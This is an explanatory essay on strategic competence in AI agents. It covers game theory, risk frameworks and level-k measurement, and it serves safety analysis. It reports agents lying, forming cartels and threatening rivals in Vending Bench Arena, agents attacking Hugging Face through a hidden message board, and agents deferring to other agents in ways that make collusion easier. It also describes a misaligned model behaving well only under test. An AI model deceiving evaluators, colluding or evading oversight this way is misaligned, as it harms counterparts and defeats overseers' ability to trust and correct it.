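# Strategic Competence in AI Agents: Whether It Matters for Safety, and What Follows for Agents That Work Among Other Agents

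## What strategic competence is and the games used to study it

AI agents now buy, sell and negotiate for people, and the result depends partly on how other agents respond. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment Anthropic ran among its staff, agents built on its language model Claude traded employees' belongings for a week, with no human intervention once bargaining had begun. One agent posted a request for a bicycle, with a budget of up to $100. Another offered a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75. The buyer's agent pointed out that the tyres and latch needed work and offered $55, the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they settled at $65.

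Neither agent could fix that price alone. Whether $55 is a good offer depends on whether the seller will counter with $65 or walk away, so the buyer's agent has to predict the seller's response. The buyer's agent had also announced the most it would pay before any seller had named a price, and a seller's agent that made full use of this might have asked for more. Agents may soon bargain like this outside the office. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reported in October that, before letting its agents bargain for users, Anthropic was consulting law firms on how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side.

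Strategic competence is the ability to predict other agents' actions and to choose and revise one's own accordingly. This definition follows *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, in which the economists Kader and Lee (2025) define strategic reasoning as choosing the best course of action by predicting and adapting to what others do. A counterpart is any other agent, human or AI, whose choices affect the outcome.

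This ability raises two questions. The first is whether it matters for safety, since the forecasting that helps an agent find a price both sides like would also help an agent trying to mislead or pressure the other side. The second is what people who run AI agents should do, given that those agents will meet other agents, some of them much better or much worse at prediction.

### Four steps

An agent with strategic competence first models what its counterpart wants, knows and tends to do. It uses that model to predict the counterpart's next action, then chooses a best response, the action with the best expected outcome given the prediction. After seeing what the counterpart actually did, it revises the model and repeats the process. In the bicycle sale, the seller's agent could model the buyer's agent from a stated ceiling of $100 and a complaint about the latch. If the buyer's agent had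 refused $65, the refusal would have been further evidence about its real limit.

Researchers divide this chain differently. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, divide it into three parts: theory of mind, strategic decision-making and strategic learning. *SOM* (2026) comes closer to the four steps, with an agent that analyses the opponent's history, infers the opponent's strategy and actions, and adjusts its own strategy in response. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VS-BENCH*, a set of visual games for testing AI models, use "strategic reasoning" to mean prediction alone. They measure it by how often a model correctly predicts the other player's next action. They score the model's own play separately, by the reward it collects, so a high score for strategic reasoning doesn't show how well the model plays.

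*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) separates two steps, from observations to beliefs and from beliefs to actions. A belief here is a probability distribution over something hidden, such as an opponent's cards or strategy. An agent can misread the history, or it can read the history correctly and then fail to act on what it learned. Keeping the steps apart is useful because the two faults may produce the same poor score but need different fixes.

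### Three neighbouring ideas

Many of the tasks people give AI do not involve another agent who can anticipate and respond to its actions. When an AI writes code, for example, the tests do not change in anticipation of what it will write. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference with the example of kicking a rock down a hill, which requires knowing the rock's mass and the slope. Kicking a person down the hill is harder to plan because the person may see the kick coming, dodge, or hit back. Task capability is skill at problems like the rock, and Kader and Lee point out that skill in mathematics or coding does not by itself imply strategic reasoning.

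Games test strategic competence to different degrees. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates new betting games for testing language models, scores each game for "opponent dependence", which is how much the relative payoffs of the available actions change when the opponent changes. A game with a score near zero can still be hard in the way a puzzle is, but a win in it is not strong evidence of strategic competence.

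Theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want, covers the modelling and much of the predicting, but it doesn't necessarily include acting on the predictions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, separate literal theory of mind, which is predicting another agent's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to it. They illustrate the difference with a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a player that always picks rock. After a few rounds, an agent could predict every move correctly and still choose among its own three moves at random, which averages zero if a win adds a point and a loss subtracts one. An agent that used the prediction would play paper and gain close to a point a round. The two agents would score the same on a test of prediction alone.

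Disposition is what an agent tends to do with its abilities, for example cooperate, exploit or deceive. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast, using the terms capability and propensity. Its propensities include cooperativeness, the tendency to prefer joint outcomes, and competitiveness, the tendency to prefer relative advantage. It treats these as separate scales because an agent can be high on both, as in a team game, or low on both. Neither scale measures strategic competence. An agent that can forecast the lowest price a seller will take may use that forecast to close a fair deal quickly or to leave the seller with almost nothing.

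### The prisoner's dilemma

One small game can illustrate most of the vocabulary of game theory. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, first tried it on colleagues in 1950. Suppose two agents have agreed to swap files, and each must send its file before seeing what the other sent. An agent cooperates by sending the real file and defects by sending junk. Each cell gives the agent's payoff, then the counterpart's.

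| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its payoffs. Defecting alone (5) beats mutual cooperation (3), which beats mutual defection (1), which beats cooperating alone (0). Defecting is the agent's best response to either move, because it earns 5 rather than 3 if the counterpart cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the counterpart defects. The counterpart faces the same payoffs, so defecting is its best response too.

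Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing only its own, because an agent that switched alone would fall from 1 to 0. The entry *Game Theory* on Encyclopedia.com gives two conditions for an equilibrium: each player's action is optimal given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. Players can therefore miss an equilibrium by choosing badly or by predicting the others wrongly. An equilibrium strategy can also be a poor choice against a particular opponent. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, but against a player that always picks rock, this scores an average of one point a round less than always picking paper.

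If both agents in the table switched from defecting to cooperating, each would go from 1 to 3. Economists call a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. Self-interest prevents this one, which makes the game a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Social dilemmas also arise in larger groups. In one example, five players start with 10 points each, and whatever they put into a common pot is tripled and divided evenly among them. A contribution of 10 returns 6 to every player, so the contributor loses 4 points while the group gains 20. If all players contribute their 10 points, they end with 30 each, and if none do, they keep their 10.

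A single round of the prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of strategic competence. Defecting scores more points whatever the counterpart does, so an agent needs to know only its own payoffs and doesn't have to predict the counterpart's move. An agent that cooperates anyway has either misread the payoff table or values something besides its own points, and an observer can't tell which from one move.

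When the game is repeated, the best choice again depends on predicting the other player. Suppose that player follows a strategy called Grim, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects forever. Let *d* be the chance, after each round, that another follows. Steady cooperation earns 3 a round, or 3/(1 − *d*) in expectation. Defecting at once earns 5 and then 1 a round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*) in expectation. Cooperation earns at least as much when *d* is one half or more. (Taking turns exploiting each other would average only 2.5 a round.) An entirely selfish agent that predicted all this correctly would cooperate, so a record of cooperation is weak evidence of a cooperative disposition.

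### What the parties share and what they dispute

Xu and colleagues sort games by their payoffs. In a cooperative game every player receives the same reward, in a competitive game the rewards sum to zero, and the rest, including the prisoner's dilemma and bargaining, are mixed-motive. Suppose the owner of the folding bike would have taken as little as $45 and the buyer would have paid as much as $85. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and their combined gain, the surplus, is $40 at any of these prices. At $65, each gets $20. Both want a deal, but every extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other, so both have a reason to hide their own limit and guess the other's. A side that misjudges the other's limit and demands too much can lose the whole surplus.

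Agents can face a coordination problem even when their interests do not conflict. For example, two agents choosing between two file formats for their work might each earn 1 point if they match and nothing if they do not. This game has two obvious equilibria, one for each format. Best-response reasoning cannot choose between them, because either format is the right choice for an agent that expects the other to pick it. The agents have to rely on convention, past rounds or a message. A milder form of conflict arises when each agent prefers its own format but would rather use the other's than fail to match.

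In pure competition one side's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent can exploit a predictable player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten who use the second, and cobras kill one in five who use the third. If nobody is chasing the fugitive, the safe bridge is the obvious choice. But if an armed pursuer on the far bank can wait at only one bridge, the safe bridge is also the natural place to wait. That gives the fugitive a reason to avoid it, but the pursuer can work this out too, and so on. Behavioural economists classify players by how many steps of this reasoning they follow, and call it level-k reasoning.

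The fugitive and the pursuer can escape the regress by each choosing a bridge at random with the right odds. If the pursuer doesn't care whether she, the rocks or the cobras kill the fugitive, then in equilibrium the fugitive takes the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the bridge with rocks 33% and the bridge with cobras 37%. The fugitive then survives about 60% of the time wherever the pursuer waits. The fugitive uses the cobra bridge most, even though it is the most dangerous, because the pursuer watches it least, about a quarter of the time.

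### Language-model agents and reasoning training

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue a text plausibly. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program. The program gives the model instructions and a description of the situation, treats its output as an action (such as an offer or a web search), adds the result to the text and calls the model again. In Project Deal, Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what price. Each employee's answers went into standing instructions for their agent. The program then looped through the agents at random, letting each post an item, make an offer or close a deal.

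The model's weights do not change during such a sale. Riemer and colleagues note that training a large model further for each user costs too much, so the model has to adapt to a counterpart using the recorded history of the interaction. Revision, the last of the four steps, therefore depends on what that record contains and how well the model uses it.

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that teaches a language model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. The model writes many attempts, a checker scores the results, and training shifts the model towards the kinds of reasoning that scored well. Kader and Lee distinguish this from prompting a model to reason step by step. Models with this training are called reasoning models, and those without it standard models. Kader and Lee describe reasoning models as exploring several strategies and catching possible mistakes, and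 they name OpenAI's o1-preview as the first. The boundary has since blurred. They point out that standard models released after o1-preview were probably trained on more reasoning tasks, and that some may have learned directly from the output of reasoning models.

Test-time compute is the amount of reasoning a model does when it answers, as distinct from its training. Researchers usually count it in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The same model can use a hundred tokens or many thousands before it answers. Shadarevian and colleagues vary the amount as a "thinking budget", while Xu and colleagues start their reasoning models with a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens and extend it when a model runs out. Reasoning models normally differ from standard ones in both training and test-time compute, so comparing the two doesn't show which factor caused a gap between them.

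Much reasoning training uses mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and no other agent is trying to anticipate it. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) calls this single-agent style of reasoning non-strategic, partly because it does not deal with uncertainty about what other agents will do. The training may still help with strategic reasoning, because it rewards working through a chain of steps, and an agent needs to do the same to work out where a pursuer will wait, given where she expects a fugitive to cross.

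## Deciding whether the capability is safety-relevant

Plenty of AI capabilities are impressive without anyone needing to watch them for safety's sake. Three tests help to pick out the ones that do need watching:

1. The capability contributes causally to some harm.
2. Its level changes how likely the harm is, or how large.
3. Knowing the level would change a decision, such as whether to release an agent, what to let it do or whom to let it deal with.

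A capability can pass these tests even if more of it doesn't mean more harm. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent closes 1,000 deals a month, and a human check costs $3 per deal. An agent that reads sellers badly might overpay by $8 a deal. If checking prevents that, the firm saves $5,000 a month by checking every deal. If the agent overpays by only $1, checking every deal loses the firm $2,000 a month. A measurement that distinguishes between these agents is therefore worth paying for. But if every plausible agent overpaid by between $4 and $8, the firm would check every deal whatever the measurement showed, and the capability would fail the third test while passing the other two.

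The third test reflects how safety researchers justify evaluations. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends using evaluation results to decide whether to start or pause a training run, whether and how to release a model, what to tell outsiders, and how tightly to secure the system.

### One ability, several uses

The case for treating strategic competence as safety-relevant has four premises and a conclusion.

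1. Predicting counterparts and adapting to them helps an agent negotiate, work in a team and defend itself against cheats.
2. The same ability helps an agent extract concessions, collude, deceive, and escalate a dispute to its own advantage.
3. Agents increasingly act where other agents affect the outcome.
4. People who knew how much of the ability an agent had would choose differently about its counterparts, permissions and supervision.
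5. So developers and operators should measure the ability and keep track of it as models change.

Few people dispute the first premise. Zhang and colleagues apply it to future labour markets, where an agent would have to infer its rivals' skill and effort from their reputations before deciding which jobs to take. They also list misuse and manipulation among the risks of the same reasoning.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda on how people and machines can find joint gains, is an early source for the second premise. It lists understanding other agents, communicating with them and making commitments among the skills that cooperation needs. It points out that all three are also useful for coercion, which it defines as getting something from another through threats or force.

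The same strategic skills can help or harm the other party, as the sale of a bicycle shows. A seller's agent that works out that the buyer leaves town tonight can offer immediate pickup or raise the price. An agent that wants to be believed has to learn what makes a message believable, whether it is honest or lying. A promise to hold the bike until noon and a threat to sell it elsewhere unless the buyer pays by noon are both worthless if the buyer expects the seller not to follow through.

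Dafoe and colleagues doubt that developers can easily train only the helpful uses of strategic competence, because competition between groups has been one of the greatest drivers of cooperative skill, and an agent that learns through competition will probably also learn to coerce. Some coercion also supports cooperation. For example, a contract works partly because each side accepts a penalty for breaking it.

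A recent case fits their worry. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post from August 2026, reports that Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and gave it some training specific to business. Claude then lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents compete to make money. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed that training from its model Opus 4.8. This doesn't show that Claude had become better at predicting its rivals, since training can change what an agent tends to do without changing what it can do.

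Dafoe and colleagues still hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill would tend to do more good than harm. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, so its harms fall on outsiders, and those harms may well be smaller than the benefits. Gains in coercive skill partly cancel out when both sides improve, as when two chess players take the same lessons. They also argue that, historically, larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic ones.

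The effects cancel out only if both sides improve. Take the folding bike again, with a seller who would accept $45 and a buyer who would pay $85. If both agents get better at reading each other, the price may stay near $65 and fewer deals may fall through. If only the seller's agent improves, the price may rise to $80, cutting the buyer's gain from $20 to $5. The hypothesis could therefore be true on average even if many encounters go badly, so operators have a reason to track the skill gap between agents that meet, as well as each agent's skill. Dafoe and colleagues also acknowledge that the chess comparison suits transfers of money better than destruction, though they expect deterrence to limit much of the destruction too.

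### How encounters between agents go wrong

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the dangers of groups of advanced agents when such groups were still fairly rare, though some already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to commanders in battle. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) describes organisations deploying agents rapidly, internally and with customers. As their suppliers and partners do the same, more of these agents will meet other agents their owners know nothing about. The department warns that these encounters can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. The third premise is therefore hard to deny, at least as a description of the trend.

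Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. The last column of the table adds the likely effect of better prediction in each case, based on the games in the previous section.

| Failure | Agents' goals | What goes wrong | Effect of better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | The same | The agents fail to work together | Usually helps, but can't choose between two equally good conventions |
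| **Conflict** | Different | The agents miss an outcome that all of them prefer | Helps them find a settlement, and helps them make effective threats |
| **Collusion** | Competing | The agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Helps them reach an understanding and keep to it |

Collusion shows most clearly why strategic ability can be good or bad depending on how it is used. Suppose two sellers' agents set prices every day, and each predicts that the other will answer a price cut with a lasting cut of its own, so neither cuts. The same reasoning led an entirely selfish player to cooperate with Grim in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here the cooperation means customers pay higher prices. The agents need not exchange any messages, and each could truthfully report that it was only doing its best for its owner.

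Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, conditions that can bring about any of the three failures. Strategic competence bears most directly on two of these factors. When agents hold private information, each has to infer what the other knows, and a bad guess can lose them the deal. When agents can't make credible commitments, each has to predict whether the other will keep its word.

Three other factors depend more on the group than on any member's skill. A small change in how agents are connected can alter the behaviour of a whole network, agents that keep adapting to one another can fall into feedback loops, and harmless systems can combine into something with new goals or abilities. The remaining two are selection pressures, such as competition that rewards undesirable behaviour, and the new openings that groups of agents give attackers. For most of these factors, one agent's strategic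 competence score would be only a small part of what an operator needs to know.

Reducing one kind of failure can increase another. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent helped make them defer to other agents. Deference is useful in a team, but it also makes large-scale collusion easier. Anderson also warns that an agent under pressure to resist exploitation may become more attached to its current goal, and so harder for people to correct.

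### What the official and laboratory lists include

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including "political strategy", the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and use political influence in settings with many other actors. Their example of evidence for it was high scores in forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations. Politics is only one arena for strategic competence, and forecasting competitions test prediction without action. Other entries on the list cover other parts of the ability. Deception includes predicting the effect of a lie on a person, and long-horizon planning includes adapting a plan to adversaries. A developer that tested for all nine capabilities would learn a good deal about strategic competence but would not have a score for it.

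The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, goes further. Its safety chapter lists sources of risk for developers to consider when identifying a model's dangers. It names 14 capabilities, including "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". A separate list of propensities includes colluding with other AI systems and "mis-coordination or conflict" with them, the three failures that Hammond and colleagues describe. A third list, of a model's circumstances and other sources of risk, includes its interactions with other AI.

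These entries are possible causes of risk. The Code names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Strategic skill could contribute to several of them. Manipulation, for example, covers attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. An agent that steadily overcharges other people's shopping agents fits none of the four very well. Developers may add other risks, and the Code mentions economic security among the matters to draw on when doing so.

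Developers who sign the Code also agree to update their risk report if they have reason to think its justification no longer holds, for example because the way people use the model has materially changed. Moving a model from a chat window into a market full of other agents could plausibly count as such a change. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law. It gives August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission's enforcement begins.

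Singer and Munga (2026) describe the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, as the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Report states that loss of control becomes more likely if a system's goals conflict with those of its developers, its users or society. This claim is about a system's disposition, and it leaves open how much strategic skill adds to the risk.

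The *Safety and Security Framework*, a model document that the evaluation group METR wrote for a hypothetical developer, uses the Code's four named dangers as its risk headings. A developer that organised all its testing under those headings could finish without testing two agents together.

The laboratories' published accounts of their tests suggest that this is roughly what happens. According to Anderson, as of late August 2026 Vending Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in the system cards that accompany new models, apart from some basic capability tests in Anthropic's card for Opus 5. Academic researchers have done more. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks that test how safely agents behave, including nine in which the pressure comes from other agents. So the methods exist in some form,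 and the main gap is their use before release.

A failure-mode analysis from October 2026 makes strategic competence a dimension of its own. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define it as the ability to anticipate others' responses, allocate resources, revise plans and adapt when first attempts fail. They write the risk from an autonomous, misaligned system as a function of seven things:

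risk = *f*(*C*, *A*, *X*, *P*, *S*, *M*, *W*)

Here *C* is capability at the task, *A* is autonomy, *X* is access to tools and other channels, *P* is persistence over time, *S* is strategic competence, *M* is how far the system's behaviour departs from what people intended, and *W* is the weakness of the safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify the form of *f*, measure any of its inputs, or assume that risk always rises with *S*, so the formula is not evidence that strategic competence is dangerous. The formula is useful for separating questions that people often run together. An evaluator can ask how good a system is at anticipating opposition without also asking whether it has bad aims.

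### The evaluator as a counterpart

An evaluator is a counterpart to the AI system being tested, because the evaluator decides what happens to the system after the test and the system's behaviour affects that decision. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that people should therefore analyse the testing of advanced systems as a game between the two. Their argument doesn't require the system to have desires or real understanding, only to behave as if it were reasoning strategically.

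All testing assumes that behaviour in the test is informative about behaviour in use. Kovařík and colleagues show how much hangs on this with a company that is about to release a coding assistant. The company thinks it equally likely that the assistant is aligned, and aims to write secure code, or misaligned, and would prefer to write insecure code once in use. It runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if all of them come back clean. By the ordinary rule for updating odds on evidence,

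odds of misalignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | misaligned) ÷ P(pass | aligned)

Suppose an aligned assistant passes every test, while a misaligned one writes insecure code in 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances. The misaligned assistant then passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If the odds of misalignment were even before testing, a clean record lowers them to less than 1 in 20,000.

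This calculation depends on the fixed 1%, which assumes that the assistant misbehaves at a constant rate. A strategic system's behaviour may instead depend on who is watching and on what follows from the result. In the extreme case, a misaligned assistant would behave well in every test. P(pass | misaligned) is then 1, the odds stay even, and a thousand clean results give the company no evidence about whether the assistant is misaligned. Real systems will usually fall somewhere between these two cases, and the company needs a rough idea of where its assistant falls.

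Strategic skill can't spoil an evaluation by itself. Kovařík and colleagues list it as one of three prerequisites for the deceptive behaviour that worries them, along with undesirable objectives and an understanding of one's own circumstances. Evaluators should still consider how strategically skilled a model is when deciding how much weight to put on a pass, and few other capabilities meet the third test of safety relevance so directly. The effect also extends well beyond encounters between agents. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a model that deceived its evaluators would worsen many other serious risks, as well as the risk of losing control of it.

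The same caution applies to tests of strategic competence. A high score shows that the agent has the ability, but a low score may only mean that the agent did not use it.

### Three objections

Serious harm can happen without any strategic skill. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this skill separately in their analysis, but they acknowledge that an error can have large consequences without any planning against others. Groups of agents can also cause harm in unsophisticated ways. Anderson describes how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. One agent justified continuing by noting that its peers were doing the same. Copying peers takes very little prediction, although the episode involved more than imitation, since the agents had also set up a hidden message board.

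This objection doesn't defeat the argument, which requires only that strategic competence contributes to some harms and changes their likelihood or size, not that it is necessary for harm. Similarly, alcohol changes the risk of a crash even though sober drivers crash too. The objection does show that a low score doesn't make an agent safe. The purchasing agent that overpaid by $8 a deal did so because it was bad at reading sellers. An operator who sees a low score can worry less about the agent manipulating others but has more reason to worry about it being cheated.

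Others hold that an agent's disposition matters more for safety than its strategic competence. An excellent negotiator that never deceives anyone is less of a threat than a mediocre one that lies whenever it can, and the passage quoted from the International AI Safety Report links loss of control to a system's goals. The Vending Bench Arena case also supports this view, since the misconduct disappeared when the training changed.

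In a simple model, the expected number of successful deceptions is the number of deals, times the chance that the agent attempts deception in a deal, times the chance that an attempt works. Over 10,000 deals, an agent that attempts deception 2% of the time and succeeds in 5% of its attempts deceives 10 counterparts on average. If its success rate rises to 50% and its disposition stays the same, it deceives 100. If it never attempts deception, its skill at it makes no difference. Predicting the number of successful deceptions therefore generally requires knowing both the agent's ability and its disposition.

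One difficulty with relying only on disposition to bring the rate of attempts to zero is that users can supply bad aims, as a hacking group did when it used Claude in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

An agent's good disposition towards its own client also doesn't protect the other side. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with the person it serves can't prevent conflict if those people want different things. The seller's agent that pushed the price of the folding bike to $80 may have been perfectly aligned with the seller.

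Disposition is hard to establish. Only three of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued assess it. They also ranked twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks, and agreement among the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance. None of the four tested how models deal with other agents, so the result doesn't bear directly on strategic conduct. It does mean that a good ranking on one safety test is weak evidence about the next. The problem is worse for the most capable agents, because the evaluator is also one of their counterparts.

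Shevlane and colleagues respond to this kind of uncertainty with the rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. The rule suits rare catastrophes. The typical harm in ordinary bargaining is a bad price, and applying the rule there would exclude any agent good enough to be worth using. An operator does better in that setting to estimate the agent's ability and disposition together.

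The last objection is that every general ability is dual-use, so the ability to predict other agents should be treated no differently. Reading and arithmetic, for example, help fraudsters. Shevlane and colleagues left generically useful capabilities such as browsing the internet and understanding text off their list, while accepting that these too could contribute to harm.

This objection is right about the label. "Dual-use" only restates the first two premises, and if the argument stopped there it would apply to far too many capabilities, including reading. The third test separates strategic competence from reading. Any agent fit to negotiate can read well, so a reading score would hardly ever change what an operator does with it. A strategic score could affect whether the operator tells the agent its true price limit, which counterparts it may face and which deals a person has to approve.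 The harm also often depends on the difference between two agents. A buyer's agent may lose money if the seller's agent predicts better, but it doesn't become worse at its job because the seller's agent reads faster.

The complaint also affects how people should measure the ability. Of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' catalogue, 24 record only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refused every request could look safe. A strategic test that counted only exploitation would have the same flaw, and an agent that never bargained would get the best score. Testing parts of the ability separately would be more useful. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that some skills may favour cooperation over coercion. One candidate is the ability to make commitments that bind several parties, as contracts do, rather than only the party making them. If so, an agent could improve in ways its counterparts would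 welcome, and a single overall score would hide this.

Strategic competence might still track general capability so closely that measuring it separately adds nothing, and only evidence can settle this version of the objection. Kader and Lee's distinction between strategic reasoning and skill in mathematics or coding counts against it, but doesn't show how much a model's abilities in the two differ in practice. The case for measuring could also weaken over time if all the models available to an operator reached the same high level. A score would then no longer help the operator choose between them, and it would be more useful to know how they tend to use the ability.

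## Measuring how far an agent predicts others

Since the 1990s, economists have measured how many steps ahead people reason when predicting one another, and researchers now use much the same method on language models. They choose a game in which each further step of reasoning leads to a different move, check that the model understands the rules, have it play many times, and infer the number of steps from its moves. They then compare the result with data from people. Kader and Lee applied this method to six models in three games.

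### Choosing a game

In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed multiple *p* of the average wins. Suppose *p* is 2/3. A level-0 player ignores the others and picks at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player expects the others to average 50 and guesses two-thirds of that. A level-2 player expects level-1 guesses and takes two-thirds again, so in general

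level-*k* guess = 50 × (2/3)ᵏ

Levels 0 to 4 guess 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and 9.9. The guesses shrink towards 0, the only Nash equilibrium.

Since every step goes down, an agent that merely knew that low numbers do well would look like a deep thinker. The two-player guessing game makes this harder. Each player has a range of allowed guesses and a personal multiplier, which both players know, and tries to match the other's guess times that multiplier. A player who misses by a distance *d* earns

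max(0, 200 − *d*) + max(0, 100 − *d*/10)

Suppose two players each try to guess a number equal to their own multiplier times the other's guess. Player A can guess from 100 to 900 and has a multiplier of 0.5, while player B can guess from 100 to 500 and has a multiplier of 1.5. Level-0 players average the middle of their ranges, which is 500 for A and 300 for B. A level-1 A guesses half of 300, or 150. A level-1 B aims for 1.5 times 500, or 750, but can only guess 500, so a level-2 A guesses half of that, or 250. Kader and Lee used 16 versions of this game that economists had designed for people. An agent that wasn't reasoning at a particular level would need a strange rule of thumb to match that level's guesses in all 16.

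In the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is the safe choice and counts as level 0. A level 1 player asks for 19, a level 2 player for 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best response is 20. No fixed pair of requests is an equilibrium, so there is no single right answer for an agent to remember.

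These games can measure an agent's level only if different levels make different moves. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) formally requires that no two levels in the tested range share a move. The prisoner's dilemma fails this condition because every level above 0 defects. Some bargaining games fail too. Suppose two players each claim some of ten coins and get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. If level 0 claims six, then level 1 claims four and level 2 claims six, so a claim of six could come from level 0 or level 2.

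Zhang and Sarkar built a game that meets the condition up to level 9. Five players sit in a ring, and each requests 1 to 20 points. A player gets 10 extra points for requesting exactly 3 fewer than the left neighbour, or 3 extra for requesting exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. As the level rises, the best request falls for a while and then jumps, so an agent that kept subtracting 3 would soon choose the wrong number.

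| Game | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beauty contest, *p* = 2/3** | 50 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| **Guessing game, player A** | 500 | 150 | 250 | 112.5 | 187.5 |
| **11–20 game** | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| **Ring game** | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 18 |

### From plays to a depth

Before collecting any plays, Kader and Lee tested each model on the rules and on best responses to known moves, repeating each question 25 times. In one question, the model is given the guesses of ten opponents in the beauty contest and must name the number that would earn the most. A model that can't answer this will also do badly when it has to predict the ten guesses, and the evaluator might wrongly blame its predictions. In the guessing game, two standard models got the best-response questions wrong almost every time, so Kader and Lee left them out.

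They then had each model play the standard beauty contest 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and compared the results with a laboratory experiment with 100 subjects. The comparison is doubtful, because the 100 plays are probably better seen as one subject answering 100 times. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, points out that human guesses spread out because people reason to different depths. Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, also spreads its guesses. After testing 360 combinations of settings in one family of models, Teo concluded that settings could reproduce some of the human spread without the reasoning that produces it.

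To turn guesses into levels, the level-*k* model treats each guess as some level's prediction plus random error. Let *f*ₖ be the share of plays at level *k*, and *h*ₖ(*y*) the probability that a level-*k* player guesses *y*. The fitting program looks for the shares that make the observed guesses *y*ᵢ most likely, by maximising

log-likelihood = Σᵢ log( Σₖ *f*ₖ *h*ₖ(*y*ᵢ) )

If 60 of 100 guesses fall near 22, 30 fall near 33 and 10 are scattered, the fit will be roughly 60% level 2, 30% level 1 and 10% level 0. Level 0 gives every whole number the same probability, so guesses that don't fit the other levels are assigned to it. Some "level-0" guesses may therefore come from players following a sensible rule that the model doesn't include.

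The cognitive hierarchy model drops the assumption that everyone else is exactly one level down. A step-*k* player instead expects a mixture of all the lower steps, in proportions set by a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts. Its one parameter, τ (tau), is the mean number of reasoning steps. A step-*k* player expects the share of step-*j* players to be

(τʲ / *j*!) ÷ Σₘ (τᵐ / *m*!), with *m* running from 0 to *k* − 1

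and guesses *p* times the average that this mixture would produce. With τ = 1.5, a step-2 player expects 40% step-0 players, who average 50, and 60% step-1 players, who guess 33.3. Together they average 40, so the step-2 player guesses 26.7. Steps 3 and 4 guess 23.9 and 22.8. A guess of 24 is thus close to level 2 in one model and to step 3 in the other, and scores from the two models aren't interchangeable.

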